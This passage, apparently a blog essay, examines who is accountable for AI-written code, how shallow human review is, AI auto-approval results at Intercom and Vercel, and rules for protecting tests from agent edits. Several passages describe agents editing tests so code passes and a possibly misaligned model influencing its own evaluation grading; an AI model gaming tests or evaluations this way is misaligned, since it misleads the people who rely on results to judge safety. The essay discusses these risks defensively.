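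An earlier post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (Seemann, 2026), cites the case of James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison for involvement in the company's emissions scandal. The case shows that courts can punish individual engineers for what their organisation did. But Volkswagen deliberately designed its software to cheat emissions tests, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen to an engineer who approved an AI-written bug in good faith.

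Seemann expects people to accept the risk, and compares this with self-driving cars. In June 2026, Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system on condition that the driver remains responsible. The driver can watch the road, but an engineer who sees only that the tests passed has no comparable way to notice a problem, and could be held just as responsible.

Making someone accountable for code gives them a reason to check whether it works, but not the time or knowledge to do so. Companies also disagree about who should be accountable. In the survey that Kerner reports, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested a change accountable if one agent wrote it, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. Another 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable.

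Having somebody who understands the code also matters for repairs, regardless of who is to blame. A passing test doesn't help an engineer fix a failure, and Osmani asks how whoever is on call at 2 a.m. will do it if even the person who submitted the code can't explain it.

### What reviewers do when the tests pass

People who want to stop reading code can point out that many reviewers already barely read it. Vercel, a web hosting company, studied a codebase where every pull request needed a person's approval. Reviewers had approved more than half of the requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which 64.7% of pull requests got no review comments before approval.

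The record of an approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or ten seconds, as Voss points out, so nobody can later tell how much checking was done. Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "already theater" still goes too far, because a reviewer can read a good change carefully and have nothing to add.

In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the purpose of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Two thirds said pull requests had grown.

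Other surveys are gloomier. TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) gives its main result in the title. The Chinese version of the announcement adds that 44% of teams saw more defects reach their users and that only 41% ran automated checks on AI-written code before merging it. A Sonar survey, reported by ITPro, found that 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but that fewer than half reviewed it before committing it.

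All three sponsors sell tools for testing or reviewing code, so they benefit if readers find these results alarming. The surveys also rely on self-reports. They are probably good enough to show that a lot of reviewing is shallow, but they can't show that passing tests are the cause, because reviewers might also skim when a change is very large or when they are tired.

Experiments in other fields make the first explanation plausible. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a monitoring task in a simulated cockpit. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people without one, because they missed events that the aid failed to flag. Psychologists call this automation bias. A set of tests that is nearly always right could easily have the same effect on a reviewer.

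The closest evidence from programming is the small TiCoder study. People in it approved a right answer that others often failed to work out for themselves, but they also rejected wrong answers. In a direct experiment, researchers would give reviewers the same faulty change, tell half of them that its tests had passed, and compare how many in each group found the fault. A team could run this experiment on its own reviewers, using its old bugs.

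### Changes that no person approved

Some companies no longer require a person to approve certain changes. The best known is Intercom, which makes customer-service software. More than 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases are "agent-driven", which its Fin team defines as an engineer describing the problem and Claude Code writing all the code. An AI reviewer approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

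The AI reviewer divides the work among several agents. One checks whether the change matches its stated purpose, another looks for logical errors, and so on. In a trial on old pull requests, the reviewer objected to a one-line change to on-screen text. The new text contradicted a rule that another part of the program enforced, although Intercom's engineers had thought the objection was a mistake. A person reading only the changed line would almost certainly have missed the contradiction.

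Intercom first tried automatic approval on just over 100 pull requests and didn't have to revert any. This is encouraging, but a true revert rate of up to about 3% could still produce no reverts in 100. In the first four weeks of a wider release, 497 changes reached production without a person reviewing them.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend and 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures don't compare AI approval with human approval, because people may have reviewed many of the AI-written changes. The two groups probably also contained different work. When agents write more than nine changes in ten, the few that people still write may well be the difficult ones.

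The automatically approved changes are also a favourable sample. The AI reviewer refuses anything too large, complex or broad, and any engineer can ask for a human reviewer. With the hardest changes removed, one would expect low revert rates even if the AI reviewer were mediocre at judging the rest.

Intercom also says that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. If people used to approve nearly every change, that would be true however good they were at reviewing. The outages show that human review doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that an AI reviewer would have done better.

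Vercel's figures allow a fairer comparison because the company sorted changes by risk first. A model labels each pull request high or low risk. A person must still review high-risk changes, such as those to payments or security, while an agent can approve the others. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway.

The groups still weren't random, since engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones they were unsure about. There were also only two reverts, and if review made no difference, both would land in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. The results support Vercel's claim that skipping review on these changes did little visible harm, but not a claim that skipping review made them safer.

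Review of the high-risk changes may have improved. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, and each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. Reviewers may have read more carefully because they had less to read. But Vercel's agent had also started posting a warning on each high-risk change, which could explain part of the rise. A person approved the one high-risk change that caused an incident, despite the warning.

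The model wrongly labels 8% of security changes as low risk, though a separate Vercel rule sends changes in protected files to a person. More importantly for disputes, Vercel's list of low-risk changes includes tests. An agent might therefore need nobody's approval to change the expected result for day 30 from a refund to a refusal, unless the classifier labelled that edit high risk.

Smaller reports have similar results. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes, which is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 0.6%. At Rewind, which backs up companies' data, people who reviewed changes its AI reviewer had approved agreed with it about 99% of the time. North's *Review is the bottleneck now* (2026) describes this as two weeks of directional data. The agreement would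 be more convincing if the people had given their verdicts before seeing the AI's.

All of these companies measure only failures that somebody noticed. If the refund function wrongly denied refunds to three customers a year, engineers might never revert it, and it would count as a success in all of these figures.

### When the model is what the test measures

AI laboratories face a version of this problem with higher stakes. To help judge what a model can do and whether it is safe to release, a laboratory runs evaluations, which are sets of tasks with programs that grade the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, discloses that the model helped debug its own evaluation infrastructure.

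This can be a sensible use of a model that programs well. Suppose a grading program rejects correct answers that end with an extra space, and the model repairs it. Somebody still has to check that the repaired program doesn't also accept wrong answers. People who see only the final score can't tell whether it does, just as A and B can't tell from a passing test who chose its expected result. A mistake like this might cost a customer a refund in the shop, but in a laboratory it could make a dangerous model look safe.

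Most such mistakes would be ordinary bugs. But a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could have a reason to influence the result. Anthropic's disclosure isn't evidence that this happened. Models do sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task it was meant to check, so a laboratory needs people who check the work itself, not only the score.

METR did this from outside in October 2026, when it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher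 risk.

METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the answer, but METR's main reason for it will weaken as models become more capable. METR had also seen examples left out of the public version of the report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer who had seen only the public version would have been more confident in the monitoring. The same applies to a reviewer who sees a summary of test results but not the tests.

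### Who may write, change and overrule a test

The best-supported rule is that someone should approve the tests' expected results before seeing the code. Models' tests catch more faults when the models haven't seen the faulty code, and TiCoder's users judged code more accurately after approving or rejecting tests for it. Both results support the rule, though nobody seems to have measured the whole procedure on a working team.

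Matteo Vaccari suggests a way to do this in an article that Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises. When AI writes the code, developers become its customers, so the most important tests are the ones a customer would recognise. Vaccari would keep them as data instead of code, which makes them easier to read and to protect from an agent's edits. For the shop, the data could be a short table:

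```
days since delivery | refund
10                  | yes
30                  | yes
31                  | no
```

The manager can check this in seconds. An agent can read the file but has no permission to change it. The engineers would also have to protect the small program that reads the table and runs the tests, because an agent could otherwise edit it to skip a row.

Changes to existing tests need a separate review. An agent that can edit a test to make it pass can overrule the person who approved the test, perhaps without anyone noticing. Some edits are necessary, because requirements change and some old tests expect the wrong result. The agent could propose each edit separately from its code changes, in a plain sentence such as "Refund requests on day 30 will now be refused", and somebody who knows the policy could accept or reject it. To keep the number of reviews manageable, the rule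 could apply only when an agent changes an expected result or deletes or disables a test.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. In the experiment with planted faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, a model had to keep revising each test until it passed. This produced many tests that enforced the faults, but the experiment didn't try a separate review of the revisions. Rewind has a similar rule for its AI reviewer, which can never edit its own instructions or policy. A person must approve every change to them, and must also merge any change that an agent wrote, even if the AI reviewer has approved it.

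A rule requiring engineers to disclose where a test came from is harder to enforce. Osmani wants each pull request to state which parts AI wrote and what evidence shows that they work. Insurers may soon ask for similar information. Charpentier (2026), in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, asks whether a company that suffers a loss can reconstruct who specified, generated, reviewed and approved the code involved.

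Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. People reporting bugs to curl soon stopped admitting that they had used AI, and the Godot project rejected de Icaza's fix because of an honest disclosure. Automatic records should work better because they don't depend on anyone admitting to using AI. Intercom and Rewind both log every AI approval in a form that auditors can search. For a disputed test, the most useful entries would be what the model's context contained when it wrote the test, and whether anyone changed the expected result after a failure. Whether AI wrote the test matters less, because a test that a model wrote from the policy is better evidence than one that a person copied from A's code.

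Finally, when an engineer thinks a test is wrong, somebody has to decide whether it is. At Rewind, anyone can call in a human reviewer by typing one command, which also stops the AI reviewer from approving the change by itself. But a human reviewer may not be the right person to settle the dispute. A dispute about day 30 should go to the shop's manager, while a dispute about whether to delay a release over it should go to whoever is accountable for the release. The author of the change can explain what it was meant to do, but shouldn't decide the dispute.

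There is little evidence that naming such a person reduces bugs, and none of these companies has measured the effect. The case for naming someone comes from disputes like the one over Easter dates, in which the test ran correctly and the maintainers still had to decide what the function was for. If the shop names nobody, whoever last edited the test will probably decide about day 30, and that may be an agent.
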